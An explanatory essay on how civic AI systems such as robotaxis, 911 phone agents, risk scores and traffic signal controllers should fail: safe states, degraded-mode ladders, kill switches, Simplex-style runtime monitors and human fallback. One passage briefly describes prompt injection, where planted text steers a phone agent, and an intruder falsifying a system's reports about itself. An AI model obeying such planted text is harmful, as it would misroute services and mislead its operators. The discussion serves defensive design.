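# How city AI systems should fail: degraded modes, kill switches and human fallback

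## City AI systems and the ways they fail

Cities use AI to time traffic signals, carry passengers, route emergency calls, run heating and power, estimate which people pose a risk, and answer residents' questions. A civic AI system is one that runs a service people in a city depend on, or makes decisions within that service. The operator can be a public body or a company, so a privately owned robotaxi fleet counts.

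Every city AI system fails sometimes, and its operator needs to know beforehand what happens next. Operators have a few basic tools for handling failure. A degraded mode is a defined way of operating with less automation, scope or speed than normal. A kill switch ends a system's ability to act, at once or in a fixed sequence, whether or not the system responds to commands. Human fallback means that people take over some or all of the system's work. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules an engineer wrote, have only a short record in city service, so much of the evidence on failing well comes from ordinary automation such as trains, air traffic control and signal hardware.

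### Four families of system

Some city AI systems control physical things such as cars, signals, ventilation and power, so their mistakes take effect in the street within seconds. According to Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026), the robotaxi company had nearly that many in August 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that it operates in 15 US cities.

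Systems that direct emergency services affect who reaches a dispatcher and how soon. In New Orleans, an AI agent answers 911 calls only when the caller is within 200 metres of a crash already in the dispatch log. If the caller confirms that they are reporting the same crash, the agent explains that responders are already handling it and asks the caller to stay on the line only if they were involved or have new information. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* reports that, according to the communications district, the agent takes 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash, and an audit of every call in the trial found all of them "processed properly". The district did not specify how it measured that.

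Other systems score people, for example on the chance that a claimant is committing fraud or a defendant will reoffend. The best-documented recent case is OXREC, a formula that estimates the risk of reoffending, which is used nationally rather than by a city. Dutch probation officers used it in their advice to prosecutors and judges about 44,000 times a year, according to Metro Nieuws' *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026). It is debatable whether OXREC is AI. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses it to explore where the line falls between classical statistics and AI in European law, while *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), classes it as a high-risk AI system. The classification matters little for how such a tool should fail, because a wrong score can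 reach the court either way.

The remaining systems watch or inform, and include cameras that look for weapons and phone lines that answer residents' questions. In September 2026, Norfolk, Virginia, put an AI agent on its non-emergency police line to answer questions such as whether to evacuate before a storm and where the shelters are. Callers can ask for a person, and calls that need police or firefighters go to a live operator. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reports that staff now handle about a third fewer non-emergency calls.

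### Faults, failures and incidents

A fault is a defect or weakness inside a system, and it may have no effect for years. A failure is a departure from what the service requires. An incident is an event in which a civic AI system causes harm, nearly does, or stops providing its service. The AI Incident Database, the public collection that *The Law of Stop* (2026) draws on, uses a narrower definition that covers harm and near-harm. A city has reason to count a stopped service even when nobody gets hurt.

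On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, records that the car detected the water, slowed down and kept driving. The flood swept the car away but injured nobody (The Washington Times, 2026). The driving software could slow for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road without stopping, and Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had this fault. The car's failure to stop led to one incident, the loss of the car. A regulator counting incidents would therefore have counted one, although thousands of other cars had the same fault.

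### Five kinds of failure

The simplest failure is an outage, in which the service stops. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's ride service, halted on the roads of Wuhan. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police attributed the outage to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger opened the door and got out.

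In a wrong-output failure, the service keeps running but gives a bad answer. Craighead County in Arkansas put an AI agent nicknamed Lezle on its non-emergency line, where it took close to 5,000 calls and handled over half of them without a dispatcher. A dispatcher recalled that in its earliest days the agent told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. The account comes from Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, a repost that relies on local television reporting, so the details deserve some caution. If the account is right, a service set up to inform callers in effect decided not to send police, and the families are less distinct in practice than on paper.

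A system can fail in conditions its designers did not plan for. In the San Antonio flood, the car's sensors worked, but the car lacked the right response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a later filing, covers cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed, either because the software did not recognise the zone or because it prioritised avoiding other hazards. On 4 July 2026, as more than 100,000 people left a fireworks show on the San Francisco waterfront, Waymo cars blocked intersections and delayed some people for over three hours, according to Small. Conditions "outside the design" are those the designers left out, which may include some that anyone could have foreseen, such as a holiday on a fixed date.

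A system can also meet its overall target while the burden falls unfairly on one group. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, a proposal for graded powers to pause urban control systems, measures this with a disparity ratio:

$$D = \frac{h_g / b_g}{h_o / b_o}$$

Here $h$ is the harm, such as electricity not delivered, $b$ is a baseline such as normal demand, $g$ is the group of concern and $o$ is everyone else. When $D$ is 1, each side bears harm in proportion to its demand. Mushkani simulated a day of power shortage in which a cost-minimising controller withheld 76.51 megawatt-hours, of which 49.72 (65%) came from customers with medical or accessibility needs. $D$ was 5.61, which implies that these customers made up about a quarter of demand. A fallback that capped the disparity withheld the same total and reduced $D$ to 0.69.

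The data were synthetic, and the controller's cost weights put the protected group at a disadvantage from the start, so the simulation is not evidence of how often real grids behave this way. But an operator watching only the total would have seen no difference between the two runs.

Finally, an intruder may take control. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats the text as an instruction. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) discusses financial firms in general terms and places the danger in systems that take untrusted input and can also act. A phone agent that takes calls from anyone and can route them fits that description, though this is an inference, not a reported attack. An intruder may also control what the system reports about its own condition, which is one reason the definition of a kill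 switch rules out relying on the system's cooperation.

### Silent and visible failures

In Wuhan, police had reports of stopped cars from around nine in the evening, but OXREC went wrong in 2018 and inspectors did not establish this until 2025. They found three defects in the software. According to Metro Nieuws, one was that the formulas for prisoners and suspects had been swapped. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid estimates from computer simulations that about 21% of cases would have landed in a different risk category under the intended formula, usually a higher one. (Its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), says approximately a quarter.) At 44,000 uses a year, 21% is about 9,000 assessments. The inspectorate did not investigate how many of these changed a probation officer's advice or a sentence, so that number is unknown.

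Shelby calls a related problem silent degradation. A model becomes less accurate because the population it scores has shifted or a supplier has changed the underlying model, but it still returns answers on time and in the expected format. Monitoring that checks only whether the service responds will miss the decline. Shelby proposes monitoring the distribution of inputs and the calibration of outputs (whether, for example, a fifth of the people given a 20% risk of reoffending do reoffend), and deciding in advance how much error counts as failure.

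OXREC is a harder case in one respect because it was wrong from its first day. A drift monitor that compared this year's scores with last year's would have missed the error. A calibration check could have caught it, but only after enough time had passed to see who reoffended. Recalculating a few dozen cases by hand would probably have been quicker, since the formula is public and, in the inspectorate's words, relatively simple.

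Probation staff were poorly placed to notice the problem. They heard in an internal podcast that their judgement without OXREC was no better than a coin toss, and the service did not explain the tool well enough for them to know when to trust its result less. The service had also grown dependent on OXREC over the years, whereas a visible outage forces an organisation to consider on the first night how to work without the system. When the inspectorate called for a quick repair or a temporary suspension, it understood from the service that suspension would seriously damage operations. The service has since announced that it will stop using OXREC for now, according to Metro Nieuws.

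### One cause, many failures

A hypothetical city with 200 intersections helps illustrate the next distinction. A learned controller on one central server uses detector data to set the green times at every intersection. A cabinet at each intersection holds ordinary signal hardware that can run a stored timing plan without the server.

Suppose each of the 200 intersections had its own controller instead of relying on the central server, and each controller was out of service for one hour in a thousand, independently of the others. On average, 0.2 controllers would be out at any time, and the chance of ten or more being out together would be less than one in ten trillion. A central server that was also out for one hour in a thousand would produce the same average, but all 200 intersections would be without control during that hour and none would be during the other 999. The two designs would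 have identical annual availability figures, but the repair crew's worst night would be much worse with the central server.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several units at once, or disables a system together with its backup. The Wuhan halt looks like one. A commentary on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes it to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop in each car, meant to minimise risk. This account is unofficial, and by early September Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also stalled many Waymo cars at once.

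The backup in Wuhan also worked poorly. 凤凰网 reports that neither the emergency button nor the phone on the rear screen brought effective help, and that traffic police had to free people, one of them after nearly two hours. But a passenger quoted by FintecDaily reached an agent in about ten seconds and left the car on the agent's advice. These accounts could both be true if a help desk sized for a few stuck cars suddenly had to handle a hundred.

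A shared fault leads to a common-cause failure only when a shared event triggers it. Thousands of Waymo cars had the flood defect, but they did not all meet deep water on a fast road in the same hour. A lost server or a bad software update, by contrast, reaches every unit at the same moment. The same reasoning applies across cities. Shelby warns that a sector built on a handful of AI suppliers has a dependency that no single firm can see. According to WVTF, Norfolk found its phone agent through Charleston County in South Carolina, neighbouring Virginia Beach already had it, and two more emergency centres have since asked Norfolk about it.

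### From detection to review

Whatever the kind of failure, an orderly response has six steps.

1. Detection: a monitor, an employee or a member of the public notices that something is wrong.
2. Decision: someone, or a rule written beforehand, judges whether the evidence is enough to act on. The evidence and threshold that start the response are the trigger, and the legal or contractual power to order it is stop authority.
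3. Downgrade or stop: the system moves to a degraded mode, or ceases to act. Either way it should end in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain for a stated time without unacceptable harm to anyone affected.
4. Human fallback: people take over what the system no longer does.
5. Restart: the system returns to normal operation once the operator has shown whatever the restart conditions demand.
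6. Review: the operator, and preferably someone independent, establishes what happened and changes the design or the procedures.

Detection, downgrade and human fallback can all take place within one phone call. In San Diego County, the sheriff's AI phone agent places a caller in the queue for a human dispatcher when it cannot work out what to do with the call, as Figueroa (2026) describes in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*. The agent can only do this when it detects that it cannot handle the call, however, and the bad advice Lezle gave crash callers suggests that a system may give a wrong answer without detecting a problem.

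After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to restrict where and when its cars could drive. Its safety board reviewed the matter and decided on a recall four days later, and in early May the company was still developing the final remedy. The restrictions therefore came well before anyone had a full diagnosis, which is the right order when a restriction causes little disruption and the danger is a car in deep water. Mushkani's scheme starts the review at the same time as the fallback, with an evidence log and a timer, so that a temporary measure cannot become permanent unnoticed.

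In Wuhan, the steps took very different amounts of time. If the unofficial account is correct, each car detected the lost connection and stopped on its own. Human help took up to two hours to arrive. Baidu suspended the service across the city the next day, and residents could hail cars again in three outlying districts about four months later. The public was still waiting for the results of the review.

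## Safe states: what a failing system should fall to

If the Wuhan robotaxis did lose their connection, stopping was probably the right first move, but the middle of an elevated ring road was a bad place to stay.

A safe state has to spare everyone affected from unacceptable harm for a stated time, and "everyone affected" includes people who never chose to use the system, such as the driver in the next lane. The time limit is there because a state that is harmless for a minute can be dangerous after an hour. One way to write this down is to let $H_i(s,t)$ be the harm that group $i$ has suffered once the system has spent time $t$ in state $s$, and $L_i$ the most harm that is acceptable for that group. The state then stays safe for

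$$T(s) = \min_i \, \max\{t : H_i(s,t) \le L_i\}$$

A safe state is safe only until the first group of people reaches its limit. If a lift stops between floors, most passengers might tolerate an hour inside, but a passenger running low on bottled oxygen might have ten minutes, in which case the stopped lift is a safe state for only ten minutes.

The operator also needs to know $R$, the time until repair or human help arrives. A function has a safe state if the system can reach a state where $T(s)$ is at least $R$. Otherwise the operator can only pick the least harmful state available and try to shorten $R$.

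The limits $L_i$ are judgements on which people will disagree. Mushkani consulted city staff and groups representing older people, disabled people and tenants about suitable fallbacks, but these partners did not endorse any of the numerical thresholds in the simulations. The scheme also sets time limits: four hours for a duty engineer's stop, 72 hours for a municipal pause and 30 days for a hold by a civic board. These are the same for electricity, buildings and signals, so they limit how long someone may exercise their authority, not how long a given fallback is safe. A building could hold a fixed temperature for months, while a power cut could endanger a patient on a home ventilator within hours.

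### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-secure

A fail-safe design stops the service to avoid harm. For example, a traffic signal that detects conflicting greens stops its normal cycle and flashes. A fail-operational design keeps the service running after a fault, usually with duplicate equipment. A 911 call centre needs this because losing the service would itself cause harm. A fail-secure design keeps access blocked, like a lock on a police evidence store that stays shut when the power fails.

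Whether a lock should open or stay locked when it fails depends on who is behind the door. The evidence-store lock would trap residents in a fire if a landlord fitted it to a stairwell. For a learned system with access to personal records, fail-secure might mean that a phone agent that cannot verify a caller refuses to read out the caller's file but still connects the call to a person.

### How a traffic signal falls to flashing

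Traffic signal hardware is ordinary automation, and its safe state has been in use for decades. That safe state would also work under a learned controller, because the safety device monitors only the lamps, not how the controller reached its decision.

The controller in the roadside cabinet decides which lamps should light. A separate unit, the conflict monitor, measures the voltage on the wires that feed them. (Newer documents call it a malfunction management unit, and WSDOT (2024), Washington State's transport department, treats the two names as synonyms.) The sequence runs like this:

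1. A technician fits the monitor with a programming card that records which movements may have a green together. Northbound and southbound through traffic usually may, and northbound and eastbound may not.
2. The monitor compares the live voltages with the card. It also looks for an approach that shows two colours at once, or none.
3. If a forbidden combination lasts long enough, the monitor cuts the current to its output relay, and the relay's contacts change position.
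4. The contacts switch the lamps from normal operation to flashing.
5. The monitor stays in fault mode until it receives a reset.

The signal monitor described in Eberle Design's *NSM-3E NEMA TS-1 Enhanced Signal Monitor Operations Manual* (2017) always trips on a conflict longer than 450 milliseconds, typically trips at 350, and does not trip on one shorter than 200. A car at 40 mph covers about eight metres in 450 milliseconds. The lower limit presumably stops the monitor from tripping on the brief electrical overlaps that occur when lamps switch. If an approach has no lamp lit, the monitor allows up to 700 milliseconds before tripping. These are one maker's figures for a unit built to TS 1, the older of two signal-equipment standards from NEMA, the US electrical manufacturers' association. A city with cabinets built to the newer standard should check the limits in NEMA's *Traffic Controller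 Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021).

A simple timer would miss some faults. In an example from Eberle Design, a broken switch makes a green lamp flicker on for 100 milliseconds about every 200 milliseconds, so the conflict never lasts 350 milliseconds without a break. The monitor therefore combines recurring pulses into one event and trips when that event exceeds a longer threshold.

The relay needs current to hold the signal in normal operation, so a monitor that loses its own supply should also send the signal to flashing. That depends on the installer connecting the contacts as Eberle Design specifies, which the company cannot enforce. The California edition of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the US rulebook for signs and signals, also requires an independent flasher and a manual switch at every signal, and the flashing must continue even if someone removes both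 the controller and the monitor (Caltrans, *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, 2026).

Under the manual, a scheduled change to flashing must wait for a set point in the cycle, and a green may not go to red without a yellow. When the monitor detects a conflict, however, the manual lets it make the change at any moment, so a driver might see a green turn straight into a flashing red. That is unpleasant, but it is better than showing a green to two crossing streams of traffic at once.

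The monitor can also be faulty, and the fault can go unnoticed until the monitor has to act. The City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) warns that a unit that has the wrong voltage thresholds or behaves erratically in heat or cold can pass the field test. WSDOT removes the monitor from the cabinet and connects it to a tester that simulates supply failures and conflicting outputs.

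More importantly for AI, the monitor checks only a few physical facts. A learned controller that kept a side street on red for ten minutes would never trip it, because no two greens would conflict. Handling that failure requires another monitor and a different fallback. Mushkani proposes falling back to a fixed timing plan with a walk phase in every cycle and a maximum pedestrian red of 60 seconds. In a simulated grid of 16 intersections, this fallback, combined with bus priority, cut the median pedestrian wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and raised the mean vehicle delay from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds. The traffic was synthetic, so the direction of the trade-off is more believable than its size.

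### Flashing signals and dark signals

A flashing signal still controls traffic. Under Caltrans' *Highway Traffic Signals* (2026), drivers must treat a flashing red as a stop sign and may enter on a flashing yellow with caution. Usually the major street flashes yellow and the others flash red, but all approaches can flash red instead. Texas is stricter after a malfunction, when TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* calls for red on every approach. Flashing yellow on the major street keeps more traffic moving, but drivers on the side street must then find a gap in traffic that does not stop.

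Pedestrians lose more than drivers when a signal switches to flashing. No steady indication may stay lit during flashing, except certain green arrows, so pedestrians get no steady WALK signal. They may still use the crosswalk, where drivers must yield to them, but a slow walker on a wide road has to rely on every driver yielding. In the formula, $T(s)$ for a flashing signal may depend on the slow walker.

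A dark signal gives drivers no instruction, so they have to follow state law. FHWA, the Federal Highway Administration, defined dark mode in the manual's 2003 edition as the lack of all signal indications, most commonly because of a power failure. Arizona drivers must make a full stop, according to *Inoperative Traffic Signals* (2015), guidance from ADOT, the state's transport department. California has the same rule, and if two drivers enter from different roads at once, the one on the left generally yields (FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*). At night, drivers have to notice the dark signal and then remember the rule.

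Temporary stop signs can control an intersection during a power cut, but if they are still there when the power returns, drivers may face a stop sign and a green light together. FHWA's *Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2023) therefore bans hand-placed stop signs in a power cut unless the agency has established that the signal will restart in flashing red and that someone will remove the sign before normal operation resumes. It allows electrically or mechanically operated signs that stop displaying their message when power returns. The same problem could arise with any backup that gives the public instructions. If a city's AI phone agent comes back online while staff are still giving callers different advice, callers could get conflicting answers even though both services are working.

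Flashing also needs electricity, so a power cut is a common-cause failure that can remove both the normal service and its safe state. Public.Law's *Public Resources Code section 25403.8*, a California statute, has a state commission set priorities for battery backup using traffic volume, accident numbers and the presence of children. The batteries can run the signal fully or in flashing red, but the safe state lasts only until they run out and the signal goes dark.

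A flashing signal may be inadequate on a busy road, even with full batteries. Caltrans advises agencies to provide for failures with flashing, manual control or police direction, depending on traffic volume and congestion. For example, an intersection that can flash safely at 3 a.m. may need an officer at 5 p.m., when traffic is heavier.

### A car that stops in its lane

The corresponding idea for self-driving cars is the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, which defines the engineering vocabulary for driving automation. It is roughly a stable stop that the car reaches to lower the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish the trip. What counts as minimal depends on what the car can still do. A car that has lost its connection but has working sensors and steering might reach a parking bay, while one that has lost its steering has to stop where it is.

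Suppose an empty robotaxi with a failed sensor stops on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The chance of a crash is low, so the stop counts as a safe state if the definition covers only crashes. Then an ambulance comes up behind the car. The ambulance's patient may be able to wait only a minute or two, so the stop is not a safe state for that patient if a remote operator needs ten minutes to move the car.

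Whether stopping is safe for passengers also depends on location. Someone in a car at the kerb can get out and walk away, but someone on an elevated ring road may be safer staying inside, even though another vehicle could hit the car from behind. In San Antonio, stopping would have been safe only before the car reached the water. A car programmed to stop whenever its confidence is low also needs a rule about where it may stop.

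Stopping in the lane can still be the best choice, because a car that cannot detect its surroundings should not drive on in search of a better place. But stopping is only a temporary measure, since the car blocks the lane until the operator gets it out of the way. The problem grows with the fleet, and a hundred stopped cars may block every route to a hospital. Regulators have begun to address this. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports new state rules on licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders.

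### Functions that cannot simply go off

Emergencies continue when a dispatch system stops, so a city can't safely switch off dispatch altogether. It may be able to switch off an AI component safely. When the New Orleans phone agent stops, calls can go to human dispatchers. Dispatchers who now get two to five of every 20 calls about a single crash would then get all 20, four to ten times as many. Switching the agent off is safe only if they can answer those calls without keeping someone with a different emergency waiting too long. A city that cut its call-taking staff because the agent was doing well would no longer be able to switch it off safely.

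Power is different because someone has to go without in a real shortage, so the system can only fall to a least harmful state rather than a safe one. Mushkani's fallback takes machine learning out of dispatch decisions, follows a fixed list of contingencies, rotates the cuts and reserves some feeders for clinics and lifts. In the simulation described earlier, customers with medical or accessibility needs still lost 14.22 megawatt-hours under this fallback, though that was far less than they lost under the original controller.

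The fallback also caps the disparity ratio, the harm one group bears relative to another, at 1.2 by default. Mushkani offers a proof that if the cap holds at every step, it also holds over any longer period. The proof has a gap because it needs the two groups' demand to rise and fall together. Suppose a one-hour shortage is followed by a normal hour. The protected group needs 90 megawatt-hours in the first hour and 10 in the second, while everyone else needs 100 and then 900. During the shortage, the fallback withholds 12% of the protected group's demand and 10% of everyone else's, which meets the cap. It withholds nothing in the second hour. Over both hours, the protected group loses 10.8% of its demand and everyone else loses 1%, a ratio of 10.8. A city that wants the cap to hold for a whole day has to apply it to the running total as well.

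Heating is an easier case. Mushkani's fallback for buildings keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24 °C and carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million, and does not lower the temperature at night when vulnerable people are present. In a simulated community centre, this removed two hours of discomfort for older visitors and used 77 kilowatt-hours more, about 1% of the building's energy. A building could stay in that state almost indefinitely as long as the boiler works.

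It is hard to choose a safe state for a system that scores benefit claims for fraud. Taking the score offline causes no accidents, but staff still have to decide which claims to investigate. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week, 20 of them fraudulent, and has staff to investigate 50. Random selection would catch one fraudulent claim a week on average, while a score that made each investigation five times as likely to find fraud would catch five. Investigating nobody would catch none. Caseworkers following their instincts might do better than chance, but the office would struggle to find out whether they did.

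Random selection is arguably the least harmful option here. Every claimant has the same 1-in-20 chance of being investigated, and the results give an unbiased estimate of how much fraud there is, which the office can later use to test the repaired score. Random selection would miss four more frauds a week than the score did, provided the score worked as well as its supplier claimed.

Payments already frozen because of the score stay frozen after it is switched off, until someone acts. The office can usually try to recover wrongly paid money later, but a family that loses its home over missed rent may not get it back. This favours resuming payment while the office reviews the cases, perhaps with an exception for very large sums. The argument does not apply to child welfare, where leaving a child in danger and wrongly removing one can both cause permanent harm. There, the least harmful state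 is probably for staff to review every referral, for as long as they can keep up.

The Dutch probation service seems to have had no such alternative ready to replace OXREC, so switching it off was a bad option even though the formula had known defects.

### Telling a safe state from a least harmful one

The most direct standard on the subject is IEEE 7009-2024, which covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The engineering body IEEE began work on it in 2017 and describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms (IEEE, 2024). A longer abstract, titled *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, adds procedures to measure, test and certify how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a poor result. The abstract for the published version does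 not mention the scale or certification, so a city should check that the standard includes both before writing them into a contract.

*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, a paper on the draft standard, attributes failures to environmental stress, worn components and the system's inadequate models of its surroundings. The failure in the San Antonio flood was of the last kind, and no check for worn parts would have caught it. Neither abstract mentions for whom or for how long a failure should be safe, so the city should specify both in its own requirements.

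It can do this by listing the affected groups for each function, estimating each group's limit and comparing the shortest limit with the time until help arrives. The answers below are judgements based on the cases above, and local conditions could change them.

| Function | State to fall to | Safe or least harmful? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal | Flashing red | Safe in light traffic | Rush hour or an empty battery |
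| Robotaxi | Parked off the road | Safe | The passenger's needs |
| Robotaxi | Stopped in a live lane | Least harmful | An ambulance or a fast car behind it |
| Building heating | Fixed temperature and air limits | Safe | A boiler failure |
| Power in a shortage | Rotating cuts, reserved feeders | Least harmful | Medical need |
| AI agent on a 911 line | Human dispatchers | Safe if they can absorb the calls | A growing queue |
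| Fraud scoring | Continued payment, random checks | Least harmful | Mounting losses |
| Child-welfare scoring | People review every referral | Least harmful | A backlog |

The time until help arrives is the estimate most likely to be wrong, as the broken five-minute promise in Wuhan suggests. A city should measure this time in a drill with many units down at once. If help takes longer than the shortest limit, the city should classify the state as least harmful rather than safe, whatever the supplier calls it.

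## Degraded modes between full operation and shutdown

Most faults do not require a system to enter its safe state. If 30 of the 200 intersections in the hypothetical city lose their detectors, the learned controller can keep running the other 170. An operator can define a degraded mode by specifying what the system may still do, what replaces the rest, how long the mode can last and what its drawbacks are. A ladder is a series of such modes, running from full operation down to the safe state.

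An operator who watches only the average wait for all vehicles can miss the harm done by a degraded mode that drops emergency priority. *SIGMA* (2026) tests a learned signal controller in simulation, with and without an objective that favours emergency vehicles. Without the objective, the average wait for all vehicles fell from 78 to 75 seconds, but the average wait for emergency vehicles rose from 23 to 72 seconds.

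The mildest modes narrow the system's area or scope, as Waymo did when it restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive after the San Antonio flood. That works if the operator knows which places or conditions the fault affects. Another mode lets the system recommend each step but requires a person to approve it. The people approving the steps need enough time to think about them. A signal controller that made a decision every ten seconds at each of 200 intersections would need 20 approvals a second.

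Going back to an earlier version is quick and helps when an update caused the problem. It would not have helped with OXREC, which was wrong from its first day. People can also do all the work themselves. Washington's Metro, which uses ordinary automation rather than AI, had operators drive its trains manually for years after a fatal crash in 2009.

A simple rule can also take over when a model fails. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), language models plan how to reconnect customers after a power cut. If the model that chooses between plans returns no answer or an invalid one, the software picks the plan that scores highest on a fixed formula. The formula adds points for restored load and critical customers, and subtracts points for voltage and line-loading violations. A city should check formulas like this one carefully, because a plan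 that breaks a limit can still score highest if it restores enough load, unless another check has already removed it.

### Switching to a simpler controller in time

The most precise theory of when to downgrade comes from control engineering. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers call the design the Simplex architecture, and it works like this:

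1. A complex controller, which may be a learned one, proposes a command. Nobody has to prove that this controller is safe.
2. A monitor works out where the command would take the system.
3. If a simple, verified controller could still keep the system safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the system has recovered, the monitor can hand control back.

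The simple controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the complex controller's whole job, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, as a preset roll and pull. The Boeing 777 has a more capable backup. According to Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The newer software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the old laws can stabilise.

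*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. Let $A$ be the set of admissible states, and let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the system is in state $x$ and receives command $u$. A set $R$ is recoverable if the simple controller $S$ never leads out of it:

$$R \subseteq A \quad \text{and} \quad f(x, S(x)) \in R \ \text{ for every } x \in R$$

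The monitor accepts a command $u$ from the complex controller only if the next state, $f(x,u)$, is in $R$. The simple controller's commands also keep the system in $R$, so a system that starts there stays there, however bad the complex controller is. This makes the design attractive for learned systems. If the next state also depends on wind or other drivers, accepted commands and the simple controller's commands must both keep the system in $R$ for all possible winds and actions by other drivers.

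The proof no longer applies once the system has left $R$. Suppose a car is heading for deep water at 40 mph, the speed limit on the flooded road in San Antonio, and the simple controller can only brake. If it brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs $v^2/2a$, or 47 metres, to stop. That braking rate comes from US road-design guidance, and *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) uses it in its traffic simulator. If the monitor waits until the water is exactly 47 metres away and the switch takes half a second, the car travels another nine metres before it brakes and enters the water at about 17 mph, even though the brakes work perfectly.

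The usual remedy is to shrink $R$ by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. In this example the margin is nine metres, so the car has to start switching at 56 metres. However, Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, write that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting an unsafe course.

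Switching too early is safe but wasteful, and it happens because engineers can rarely calculate the whole recoverable region. They use a smaller region that they can prove is recoverable, so the monitor takes control away sooner than it needs to. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues reduce this waste by certifying regions in advance for several simple controllers and letting the monitor choose between them. They tested the design on a small wheeled robot, with urban parcel delivery as one possible use, and the robot stayed safe when they injected faults. The monitor's calculations took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than 10% of the time between commands.

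A city might want to use an older learned model as its backup, but nobody can verify that model beforehand either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. With these checks, F-16 aircraft in one case study avoided collisions even though their neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. But the checks need a model of how the aircraft move, and many city systems have no comparable model.

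### Systems without a recoverable region

A child-welfare score has no equivalent of a vehicle's braking distance, because nobody can write down $f$ for a family. Without $f$, nobody can calculate $R$ or test whether one more decision is recoverable. The harm may also appear months after the decision, so a switch could come too late without anyone knowing it at the time.

Sha gives an example that works without a physical model. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a verified check tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. This works because it is easy to recognise a sorted list. For a risk score, a check can confirm that the number is in range and that the software applied the intended formula, but not that a child is safe. Such a check would have caught the swapped formulas in OXREC.

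The operator therefore loses the guarantee and has to rely on statistics about past cases. It can partly compensate by delaying actions it cannot undo, for example by continuing benefit payments during a fraud review. This administrative delay creates something like a recoverable region, but not when a child may be in immediate danger.

### A ladder for traffic signals

The hypothetical signal network could have the following ladder. The durations are rough judgements, and a real city would have to test them.

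| Mode | What the AI still does | What replaces the rest | How long it can last | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | Sets green times everywhere | Nothing | Indefinitely | None |
| Smaller area | Sets green times where detectors work | Stored plans elsewhere | Weeks | Poor coordination where the areas meet |
| Limited changes | Adjusts stored green times by up to five seconds | Stored plans | Weeks | Slow response to crashes |
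| Local rules | Nothing | Each cabinet extends a green while cars keep arriving | Months | Little coordination between intersections |
| Fixed plan | Nothing | Green times stored for each time of day | Until traffic patterns change | Green time for empty roads |
| Flashing red | Nothing | Drivers stop and take turns | Hours in light traffic | Delay and risk to slow walkers |
| Police direction | Nothing | An officer at each busy intersection | One shift | Officers taken from other work |

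A failing system should sometimes skip a degraded mode. The local rules need detectors, so a network that has lost most of its detectors should go straight to the fixed plan, which uses none.

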